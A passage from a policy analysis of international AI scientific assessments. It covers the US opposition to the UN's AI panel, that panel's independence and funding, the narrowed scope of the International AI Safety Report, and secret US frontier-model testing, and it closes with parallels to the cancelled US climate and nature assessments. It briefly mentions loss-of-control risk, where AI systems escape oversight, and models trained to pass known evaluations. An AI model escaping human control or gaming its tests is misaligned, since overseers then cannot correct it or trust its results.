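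The resolution offers a better argument for the American objection than the one Lovelace made in public, which invites the obvious reply that a scientific panel does not dictate anything. The panel's report goes to the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must then consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. Many supporters hope this process will lead to international rules. On the day of the vote, Spain's representative said that AI demanded governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". A government that wants no global rules has good reason to object early, before years of agreed findings make such rules look like the natural next step, especially if its companies lead the industry and would have the most to lose.

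Other parts of the American case are weaker. Few of the panel's members are citizens of authoritarian states. China has two members, the same number as the United States, and Russia has one. The complaint about transparency has some basis, because the resolution did not require António Guterres, the Secretary-General, to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. It did require a public call with published criteria, and Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates.

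It is also hard to argue that AI lies outside the UN's competence when the United States itself brought the subject to the Assembly two years earlier. CSIS points out that even Trump's first administration supported voluntary international principles on AI through the OECD and the G20. The second administration has at least been consistent since September 2025. When Kratsios repeated its position in New Delhi eight days after the vote, he said the administration had stated it "many times" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

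### How other governments answered

Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN. The Group of 77 (2026) supported the Secretary-General's list and regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". Like the Americans, it appealed to sovereignty, but it did so in support of the panel. It wanted impartial scientific guidance so that developing countries could design their own policies and gain "technological autonomy". Few of these governments can test an advanced model themselves. Uganda's representative said at a later meeting that developing countries lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate such systems. Without an international panel, they would have to rely on what AI companies and more powerful states tell them.

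Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. It welcomed the panel and called on the 40 members to uphold its scientific excellence and independence, which it considered essential to the panel's legitimacy. This call indirectly addressed the American worry about political influence.

Britain voted in favour, but its representative said that governments would use the panel's reports widely only if they trusted its independence, rigour and ability to reflect different perspectives. He urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The International AI Safety Report already had published rules of this kind. For the UN panel, the Assembly had decided who could serve and what they should produce, but had said almost nothing about how 40 people should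 agree on a text. Published rules would let a sceptical government check whether anyone had interfered.

Other countries also had doubts about the panel. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI governance and a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Ukraine's representative said this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Tunisia also abstained. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, although it belongs to the Group of 77. Seventy-two states recorded no vote.

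### Why the vote did not stop the panel

The Assembly appoints the panel by majority vote, so the United States could not block it alone, and only one other country sided with it. America's partners in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. These countries all wanted the panel to exist, though they disagree about many things, including how much it should say about risk.

The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, three weeks after Trump is due to leave office. Governments do not have to approve each report or renew the appointments every year, so the United States cannot raise the same objection before each publication. To replace the members sooner, the United States would have to persuade the Assembly to change its resolution.

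The United States also cannot withdraw its citizens from the UN panel, because the panel's experts represent only themselves. It could take its name off the International AI Safety Report and leave its seat on that report's advisory panel empty, because that seat belonged to the government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists two Americans, Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who studies AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, a specialist in computing and linguistics at the University of Colorado Boulder. Both kept their places after the United States voted against the whole list of experts.

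Besides those two, the panel has six members of other nationalities who hold posts at American universities. Hoda Heidari, who is from Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and two of the others teach at Princeton. Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Google DeepMind each employ a member. The panel can therefore draw on inside knowledge of American research and companies, but none of its members can tell it what the US government has learned from its own tests.

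The panel's working methods also prevent any one member from blocking a report. Bengio and Ressa explained these methods to the Assembly on 19 June 2026, and Bengio said that no individual could veto what most of the panel thought (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members divided into seven working groups by subject, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven, handled urgent editorial decisions. At the end, each member could read the whole text and either sign off or refuse. The report would have recorded any refusal, but nobody refused.

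This spreads authority much more widely than in the International AI Safety Report, where the chair settles the text and a British minister appoints the chair. The UN panel is therefore harder for one government to influence and less dependent on Bengio. But agreement among 40 people tends to produce cautious findings. Ressa warned the Assembly that the members had worked toward a middle position, so the report would show only the minimum of what concerned them.

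### From Madrid to Geneva

After their appointment, the 40 experts had less than five months to produce a report for the first Global Dialogue. Most attended two or three online meetings a week. They met in person in Madrid in April, at Spain's invitation. Bengio credited that meeting with settling the report's structure and scope.

Thirty-five delegations spoke at the June briefing, but the United States did not. China hoped the panel would make practical, actionable recommendations and wanted capacity-building to be a core subject. Kenya and the Philippines also expected recommendations. Russia asked how the report would treat the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few countries. India urged the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy, and Switzerland agreed that political recommendations were not the panel's job.

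Bengio sided with India, telling the delegates that the panel would not make recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. The United States shared India and Switzerland's interest on this point and had more reason than either to say so, but it stayed silent and left them to defend the limits it cared about most. CSIS had warned the previous autumn that American disengagement would leave a gap for China to fill, and the June meeting was a small example. The American silence did not change the outcome, because the co-chairs still held to the mandate.

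The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, and the co-chairs presented it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, this was the first AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, civil society and researchers. Luxembourg had promised to send its prime minister. The United States took part only at working level, through Katie Strickland, but it had stayed away from the launch the previous September. American officials apparently wanted their views heard in the Dialogue even though their government had called it an overreach.

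They would have found some of their suspicions confirmed. Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global governance system for AI, and proposed that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The panel's report only described the evidence and left policy to governments, as the Assembly had asked. But a government that hears both messages at the same meeting may not distinguish the scientists from the Secretary-General who recommended them.

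Experts who spoke with Tanner and colleagues later in July were fairly positive about the meeting. Several thought the panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and could not see what would follow from it.

The EU had asked in June how the panel would keep up with a technology that changes too quickly for yearly reports. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel would publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. Ressa said the members had discussed subjects for the briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of different ways of governing AI. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

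### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, Tech Policy Press published a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors, who conclude in the title that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Tanner and colleagues included the critique in the reading for their discussion. It is narrower than Lovelace's, since one can believe that the UN should assess AI and still think that the panel has yet to show it is free of outside influence.

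The EU, which strongly supports the panel, had raised a similar worry three weeks earlier. Its representative asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. She also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal deliberations. The question was fair. The Meta employee leads research on the alignment and governance of advanced AI, which is close to the centre of the panel's subject. Neznamov works for a Russian state bank and chairs his country's national AI ethics commission.

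Ressa answered that members disclose their interests continually, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. She said members raise any concern about undue influence openly with one another. She welcomed interest from governments and companies but distinguished it from interference.

These protections are sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check them. Strict confidentiality keeps lobbyists away from the drafts and also prevents readers from seeing who argued for what. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public but does not require the panel to publish its members' disclosures. In June, four months after first calling for public procedures, Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs had by then described much of their process aloud, but neither answered the question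 at the meeting.

The evidence so far does not show that any company or government has influenced the panel's findings, but it also gives a sceptic little reason to rule this out. Publishing the disclosures and the working rules would take very little effort and would answer Tucker, Dignum and their co-authors better than further assurances. It would probably not satisfy the United States, whose main objection is to the UN's role, but it would matter to governments that support the panel and will have to defend its findings at home.

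### Money and renewal

The General Assembly gave the panel no budget, so the panel depends on staff from across the UN system and on voluntary contributions. This makes it vulnerable to American decisions unrelated to AI. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, according to the Stimson Center's *How to Deal With Trump at UNGA 80*. American payments have often been late under presidents of both parties. The Trump administration went further in 2025, when its first package of spending cancellations cut $1 billion from accounts that fund the UN and related work.

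The United States can therefore hurt the panel without targeting it. If the UN is short of money, every department has fewer staff to lend, and a new body without its own budget line is in a poor position to compete for them. Being outvoted 117 to 2 does not weaken this pressure. A country loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two full years of contributions, but the United States has already shown that it can be outvoted on AI and still withhold money.

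The sums may be small enough for others to cover. Britain's known contracts for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came to less than £800,000. The UN panel has to bring together more people and work in more languages, but it does not need the resources of a large agency. Its members rely on occasional meetings in person, and Bengio asked the Assembly in June to keep funding these meetings. Governments can also help without a new UN decision, as Spain did by offering to host the first meeting.

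Voluntary funding, however, is less predictable than a regular budget. If it came from AI companies, it would deepen doubts about the panel's independence, even if every donation were made public. Contributions from several mid-sized countries would be safer, because the panel could survive losing any one of them.

The choice of the next Secretary-General may matter as much as the budget. Guterres, who recommended the current members and has championed the panel, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will decide how much staff time the panel receives. If the panel continues beyond 2029, the Secretary-General will also recommend its next 40 members. The United States has no veto over the panel, but it can veto candidates for Secretary-General in the Security Council. There is no public evidence that it has used that veto with AI in mind.

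The Global Dialogue has a weaker mandate than the panel. The General Assembly said it should take place every year but arranged only two sessions, one in Geneva and another in New York in May 2027. The experts who spoke to Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that governments have authorised only one more session after Geneva. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so they could end up writing reports for a meeting that no longer exists. Their co-chairs could still brief the Assembly twice a year, but those briefings last a morning and do not include companies and researchers in the discussion.

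Governments can decide the future of both bodies when they review the Global Digital Compact. The resolution assigns that review to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues expect it to coincide with the New York session in May. The Assembly "may" decide during the review whether the terms of reference should continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

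If the question comes to a vote, the result in February 2026 suggests that the panel would win easily. But governments usually try to settle such reviews by consensus, as they did when they created the panel, and a single country has far more influence over a text that everyone is trying to agree on than over a vote of 193 members. The United States could offer to let the panel continue in exchange for a narrower remit, a weaker connection to the Dialogue or the end of the Dialogue altogether. The panel's supporters would then have to decide whether to accept those terms or call a vote.

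## Whether the change altered what the assessments cover and can see

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in February 2026, dropping some of the subjects that the Trump administration most dislikes. These cuts need an explanation, because an assessment can keep its staff, money and deadlines and still give way to a sponsor by narrowing its scope. Governments can also weaken an assessment without changing its text by keeping their own findings secret, as the United States began to do in mid-2026. The United States may also press for a narrower remit for the UN Scientific Panel when governments review it in 2027.

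### What the second edition dropped

Both full editions sort risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI across society. The first, which the UK government published in January 2025, has sections on 13 risks, and the second has sections on eight. The table gives the approximate length of the main sections, based on the tables of contents. The comparison is rough because the layouts differ.

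| Risk | First full edition (2025) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 pages | 7 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | 7 pages |
| Labour markets | 9 pages | 5 pages |
| Human autonomy | none | 7 pages |
| Environment | 11 pages | none |
| Bias | 8 pages | none |
| Privacy | 5 pages | none |
| Copyright | 5 pages | none |
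| Market concentration | 5 pages | none |
| Gap between countries in AI research | 4 pages | none |

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the new edition is narrower and give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out. They do not mention that they also dropped the sections on market concentration and the research gap. Together, the omitted sections filled more than two-fifths of the earlier edition's pages on risks.

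The longest section on any risk in the first full edition was about the environment. The longest is now about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A new section on human autonomy covers evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also covers "companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness.

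### An older argument about tone and breadth

Government nominees were arguing about the report's framing well before Trump returned to office. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, included two dissenting views, both from the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

Seoighe complained that the report's tone was too negative, partly because he thought it could lead policymakers to take less notice of the report. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did.

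He also thought it covered too little. He asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a "significant omission".

Seoighe's first objection sounds a little like Vance's remark in Paris about hand-wringing, but Seoighe wanted a report that would persuade more governments to act. Ireland kept its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel and is named in the second edition.

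Bengio partly met the request for breadth. In a note at the end of the interim version, he promised more on the environment and on the "AI divide" that keeps people around the world from benefiting equally, but warned of trade-offs between breadth and depth. The first full edition expanded on both subjects, as promised. The second cut them, so any influence the Irish dissent had on the report's scope did not last.

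### What ministers wrote in the forewords

Ministers write the forewords, so these show how the sponsors want readers to see the report. The British forewords changed noticeably in less than two years. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called AI safety "a shared global issue" and wrote about guarding against harms. Her South Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho, titled his foreword as a call to action on AI safety and listed biased algorithms and systems that exceed human control among his concerns.

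In January 2025 Peter Kyle and the French minister Clara Chappaz began their joint foreword with the opportunities for economic growth, better public services and better lives. They then made these benefits conditional on safety, writing that there would be no adoption of AI without it because "safety brings trust".

Kanishka Narayan's foreword of February 2026 no longer includes that condition. He uses the word "safety" only in the report's title and his own job title, and he does not mention risks. He describes the need for a shared understanding of AI's capabilities, and ends by looking forward to security, opportunity and growth for every country.

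Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government was about to host a summit on AI's benefits, kept more of the earlier vocabulary. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and praised practical measures such as testing models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He also listed concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although the edition no longer had a section on market concentration.

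The British change fits the government's wider turn toward security and growth, but it was gradual. Kyle was already writing about growth before the Paris summit and before he renamed AISI. The forewords are also poor evidence of what the rest of the text covers, since the pages after Narayan's are almost entirely about the risks he left out.

### Why the scope narrowed

Pressure from sponsoring governments could explain the missing subjects, which should then be the ones those governments disliked. The omission of bias and the environment fits US objections, but the treatment of loss of control does not. Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the UN in September 2025, and the edition published five months later gave loss of control its longest section on any risk. If Bengio's team narrowed the scope to keep US support, it did not succeed.

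British pressure would fit the changes better. AISI had stopped working on bias, and Kyle had kept harm from AI models themselves within its remit. But a government concerned mainly with security and growth had no obvious reason to want a new section on human autonomy. France and India had reason to ask for nearly the opposite changes. France had made AI's energy use a theme of the Paris summit, and Vaishnaw asks in his foreword for fair access to computing power and data.

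Bengio says he narrowed the report so that it would complement other assessments, including the UN Scientific Panel's. Consistent with this, most of the subjects he dropped appear in the panel's July 2026 report, which discusses discrimination, privacy, the environment, and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Only copyright has no obvious place among its headings.

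The timing was awkward, though, because Bengio was leaving subjects to a panel that did not yet have any members. The planning phase for the second edition ended in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the panel, and the Assembly appointed the members nine days after the edition came out. Governments had promised such a panel in 2024, so it was reasonable to expect one, but for five months neither assessment had a current account of those subjects. The panel also writes about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, rather than leaving them to Bengio's assessment.

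A third explanation is that the writers needed to narrow their focus. They argue that they are most useful where scientific evidence is most limited, because policymakers there face an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, their measures may not work, and if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Writers who followed this principle would drop subjects with a long research literature, such as bias and privacy, and keep more uncertain ones, such as loss of control and the effect of AI on jobs.

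The writers kept to this focus fairly consistently. The main exception is harm from AI-generated content, which kept its section even though they consider the evidence for it robust. The edition, measured up to its conclusion, is also about a third shorter than the previous one. The writers justified the focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments singled out the risks at the frontier of AI. They noted that the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy.

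Focus and the wish to complement the UN panel therefore explain the cuts better than pressure does, but governments may still have had a quieter influence. Bengio narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", and governments' nominees advise on what a report should cover. A sponsor with no interest in bias could have said so through this ordinary process, without threats or demands. The report includes none of the nominees' comments except formal dissents, so outsiders cannot tell how much a government's preferences counted.

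### The seven domains of the UN panel

The UN panel, which also covers opportunities, divided its preliminary findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic effects;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

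This is close to what Seoighe asked for in 2024. The panel discusses benefits at much greater length than Bengio and colleagues do in the second edition. It reports, for example, that more than 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system for biology. It also shows what readers lose when an assessment stops covering bias. Most AI models work well in only a few languages, and the panel cites a machine translation of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides".

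The breadth left little room for each subject. All seven domains together fill about 18 pages, and security, systems and the environment share three of those pages. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report had 11 pages on the environment alone. The UN panel has nominally taken over the dropped subjects, but it will need its full annual report or its thematic briefs to treat them in similar depth.

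The panel was no milder about the gravest risks despite its wider scope. It warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The central warning on the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards are weak.

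Lovelace had feared that authoritarian governments would influence UN bodies on AI. The preliminary report offers little support for that fear. The panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, and it warns that concentrated computing power could help authoritarian rule. Its Chinese and Russian members approved the report along with the other members.

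A critic in Washington would have a stronger case against the passages on governance. The panel makes no formal recommendations, but it describes one change in regulation as "the most urgent governance shift required". It also calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuous talks between governments, companies and scientists. Both statements come close to policy advice, and the second favours the UN, which created the panel. India and Switzerland, which had asked the members in June to avoid such advice, might also object.

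### Why published evidence matters so much

An assessment can cover a subject well only if someone has published evidence about it. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. As with the first edition, they could not use classified government tests or companies' confidential data. Company reviewers could point out mistakes, but readers cannot check a claim that has no public source.

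The first full edition, written by 96 experts, had already relied on one company's announcement for its account of a major development. After the writers had finished but before publication, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a new model that did much better than any before it on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note to the front of the report, giving the scores OpenAI had chosen to release and saying that there was no public information about what the model could do in the real world.

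Because the assessments rely on published evidence, neither the experts nor the delegations that read their reports can tell whether a question is unanswered or has been answered in secret. Both assessments list "evidence gaps", meaning questions that researchers cannot yet answer. The UN panel's list includes how much AI helps people outside governments to make biological weapons, and some governments may know more about this than has been published.

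### American testing moves out of public view

In the spring of 2026 the American government seemed to be taking dangerous AI capabilities more seriously. In early May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

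According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days. In May the Commerce Department took the details of the three testing agreements off its website without explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns cybersecurity above all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The testing arrangements work in several steps:

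1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets that definition.
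4. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that some defenders get the model early.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days of access. Officials may share test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments or international bodies.

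The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that a classified threshold would let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Even the list of models the government considers dangerous may therefore stay secret from the people writing an assessment. If the NSA raised the threshold, readers elsewhere could not tell whether models had become safer or officials less strict.

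In the same month, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its test reports. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models inside the government. The executive order did not require CAISI to stop publishing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

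### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. Semafor reported that it was expected to resemble the tests already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would see the details, which would leave researchers and American allies not knowing what it contained. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the government had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself, so secrecy rules did not require officials to withhold it.

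People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, which developers release for anyone to download. The exclusion matters for the assessments because independent researchers can test open models themselves. The government will be collecting evidence on the models that outsiders find hardest to examine, and it has not committed to releasing the results.

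Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had already seen it. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought these revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with the group.

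There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because a detailed test of hacking ability can show attackers what to try, and developers who know the questions can train a model to pass. These risks justify hiding the test questions and the most sensitive results, but they do not explain why the public cannot know which broad abilities the government measures or who decides what happens next.

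Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took roughly this position in June. He accepted that the NSA should handle the gravest threats and asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed to CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Khanna (2026), writing for the Democrats on the House committee on China, made a similar complaint in August about unpublished findings on Chinese models.

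Both arguments are about competition with China, not international assessments. They suggest that a government can have selfish reasons to publish its findings. If CAISI starts publishing again, it will probably be because Congress wants to warn American companies about Chinese AI. Foreign experts would also benefit, although they would get more reports on Chinese models than on American ones.

### How much evidence is left

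The new secrecy can have done little damage to either assessment so far. Bengio's team stopped adding research to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report six months before the executive order, and the UN panel published its preliminary report only four weeks after the order. The panel's annual report, due in May 2027, and any third edition of the safety report will be the first real tests of the secrecy's effect.

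Those writers will still have a lot of evidence to draw on. AISI has published measurements of AI's cyber abilities and a detailed analysis of a serious incident during one of its own tests. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Academics can also study open models without any government's permission.

Bengio and colleagues could have written much of the second edition's material on cyberattacks without CAISI, because they drew on such sources. They cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, and companies' own analyses of how criminals and state-linked groups use their models.

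But public evidence is a weaker basis for some subjects than for others. The edition reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Readers have to rely largely on the developers' own accounts of those tests. The edition also notes that companies have reasons to withhold important information. In 2024, Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He let them review the later editions, partly because they do so much of the research.

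A second government laboratory that published its results would make it easier to check both the companies and AISI. CAISI was the obvious candidate. AISI cannot fully replace it, because the US government can delay AISI's access to American models, as it did in September. American secrecy can therefore also limit what the British institute can publish.

### Stopping payment and stopping publication

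When a government stops funding an assessment, everyone involved soon finds out, and another country or a foundation can make up the loss.

A government that keeps studying the risks but stops sharing its findings damages the assessment in a different way. The assessment still comes out on time, at the same length and with the same experts, but nobody can say what is missing. Another donor's money does not help much, because few governments have the NSA's expertise or the same influence over the leading companies.

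A government usually stops paying for a report on risks because it has lost interest in them or thinks they are exaggerated, but it tends to classify its tests because it thinks the risks are real. The United States did something close to both within a few months. In February its officials declined to back a public report on the dangers of advanced AI, and by June they considered one of those dangers serious enough to need secret tests run by an intelligence agency.

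A government that worries more about AI is not necessarily more useful to an assessment. If more governments come to see advanced AI as a national security threat, as Britain and the United States already do, they may classify more of the best evidence. AISI has kept publishing since it moved closer to the security services, but no law requires it to.

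## What happened when sponsors left assessments in other fields

The two AI assessments kept their staff and met their deadlines despite losing American support. Environmental assessments have suffered greater losses since January 2025, mostly because of decisions by the US government. The US National Climate Assessment lost its authors and staff, and the US National Nature Assessment lost its mandate and federal support. The IPCC lost a member government, and the UN's Global Environment Outlook was published without a summary agreed by governments. Scientists continued the work in some form in all four cases, but they could not replace everything, and some replacements took more than a year.

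### The National Climate Assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the US government to assess changes in the global environment at least every four years. The fifth National Climate Assessment came out in 2023, so the sixth was legally due in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). The USGCRP brings together 15 federal agencies and departments and produces the assessment. In August 2022, its small coordination office had three employees on loan from agencies and 25 contractors.

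In April 2025 the government reportedly cancelled the contract that supported this office. On 28 April it dismissed the authors, telling them it was reevaluating the assessment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Authors for Forthcoming Sixth National Climate Assessment Disbanded by Trump Administration* (2025). TerraDaily reported that about 400 people had been contributing and were almost a year into the work.

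Within four days of the dismissals, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) invited researchers to submit papers on climate change in the United States to a special collection across more than 29 of their journals. They opened submissions in September 2025 and offered to reduce or waive fees for authors in financial need. The first paper appeared on 22 September 2026, almost 17 months after the dismissals. It has 175 authors and covers 22 topics, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers call for urgent overhaul of U.S. climate assessments*, but it mainly sets out what research future assessments will need.

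AGU and AMS never claimed that their *U.S. Climate Collection* would fill the gap, and they describe it on its website as "not itself an assessment". An assessment's organisers decide which regions and sectors it must include and find people to write about them, while a journal mostly depends on what researchers choose to send. Journal reviewers also judge papers one at a time, so nobody has the job of weighing the whole literature and telling readers how confident to be about each conclusion. The collection has no official recipient, whereas the law requires the government to submit the National Climate Assessment to the president and Congress, after reviews by federal agencies, the public and the National Academies.

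How much decision-makers lost is debatable. Joe Árvai, a decision scientist who helped review the fourth edition, thinks the assessments were very good at describing the risks but largely failed to set out options for dealing with them. In an article that Columbia Gorge News republished in July 2026, he compares them to a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then ends the appointment. He wanted a searchable library of cases showing how particular places had managed climate risks and what happened next. The journal collection accepts studies on how to design better assessments, so it might eventually help with this. But its first paper came out only in September, so governments have had little to use.

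Meanwhile, in December 2025 the administration invited a group of researchers known for their scepticism about climate science to restart work on the sixth edition, according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*. (AGU publishes Eos, so it is not a neutral observer.) The same group had written a Department of Energy report that the administration used to justify rescinding its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. By July 2026 the government had revived the programme under Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who often criticises climate science on social media. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reported that Wielicki had been asking on X what the next edition should include. A White House spokesperson said that others had used the programme for political agendas and that the administration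 would make sure it fulfilled its legal mandate.

On 25 August 2026 the new leadership proposed adding caveats to the 2023 assessment that would call its highest-emission projections "implausible". *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) points out that the leadership proposed no such caveat for the lowest-emission projections, which assume very deep cuts.

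Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and one of the journal collection's lead organisers, asked the government to withdraw the proposal. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), he agreed that the highest scenario is unlikely. One set of projections he cites puts the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at about 0.5%. But the 2023 assessment had already labelled it "Very High", and its "Very Low" scenario is even less likely. His main objection was that improbable scenarios can still be useful, since engineers design flood defences for events they do not expect. He thought any revision should go through the full process of a sixth assessment, including outside reviews.

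The 1990 law that requires the assessment did not protect the people writing it. It may even have given the administration a reason to take over the assessment rather than let it lapse. In a draft proposal, the Climate Working Group, which wrote the Energy Department's report, argues that the 2023 edition fails to meet the law's requirements and "must be replaced". The scientists the government dismissed may therefore soon have to compete with an official sixth edition that many of them would not trust.

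The 2023 text is still available in its original form because others copied it. The administration took the report offline in summer 2025, and Climate.us, an independent website, put up a copy, as it explains in *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). If the amendment goes through, readers will be able to find both an amended official version and an unofficial copy of the original.

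### The National Nature Assessment

The nature assessment has done considerably better, despite a much weaker legal basis. President Biden ordered it in April 2022, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The team was weeks from delivering its first draft, according to the University of Washington's *Assessment of nature in the US now available for public comment* (2026). The team decided to finish the report independently, first as United by Nature and later as The Nature Record.

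In MPR News' *Trump canceled a landmark nature report. Scientists are publishing it anyway* (2026), Danielle Ignace, who led one of the chapters, explained why the work could continue. The authors had always been volunteers, and most came from universities, charities and companies, so they didn't depend on the government for pay. Some federal employees had to leave, which hurt certain chapters more than hers. The project also lost its administrative staff, technical support and funding for an outside review.

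Private foundations covered most of these costs. The group raised more than $3 million in about a year. The Resources Legacy Fund, an established non-profit, became its fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and manages donations for the project. Phil Levin, who had directed the federal assessment, stayed in charge. He wrote in The Nature Record's *Reintroducing Our Project* that in autumn 2025 he and his deputy were still running the project day to day, with about 180 authors, and were about to hire more staff. Seven outside experts formed a "Secretariat" that met quarterly to guide decisions.

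The North Carolina Institute for Climate Studies (NCICS) did some of the less visible work on the federal report and continued it on the independent one. Its staff edit the chapters, draw the scientific figures and supply the software that manages production. Keeping NCICS probably saved months, because the team did not have to find new editors and teach them how an assessment of nearly 900 pages fits together.

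The authors met again in summer 2025 and published an 868-page draft for public comment in March 2026, about 14 months after the cancellation. The federal plan had been to publish a draft in early 2025. The final version was due online in autumn 2026 and as a book from MIT Press in 2027, according to the University of Georgia's *Putting America's nature on the record*. The US Geological Survey had also given autumn 2026 as the date for the original federal report, so the team planned to make up the lost year.

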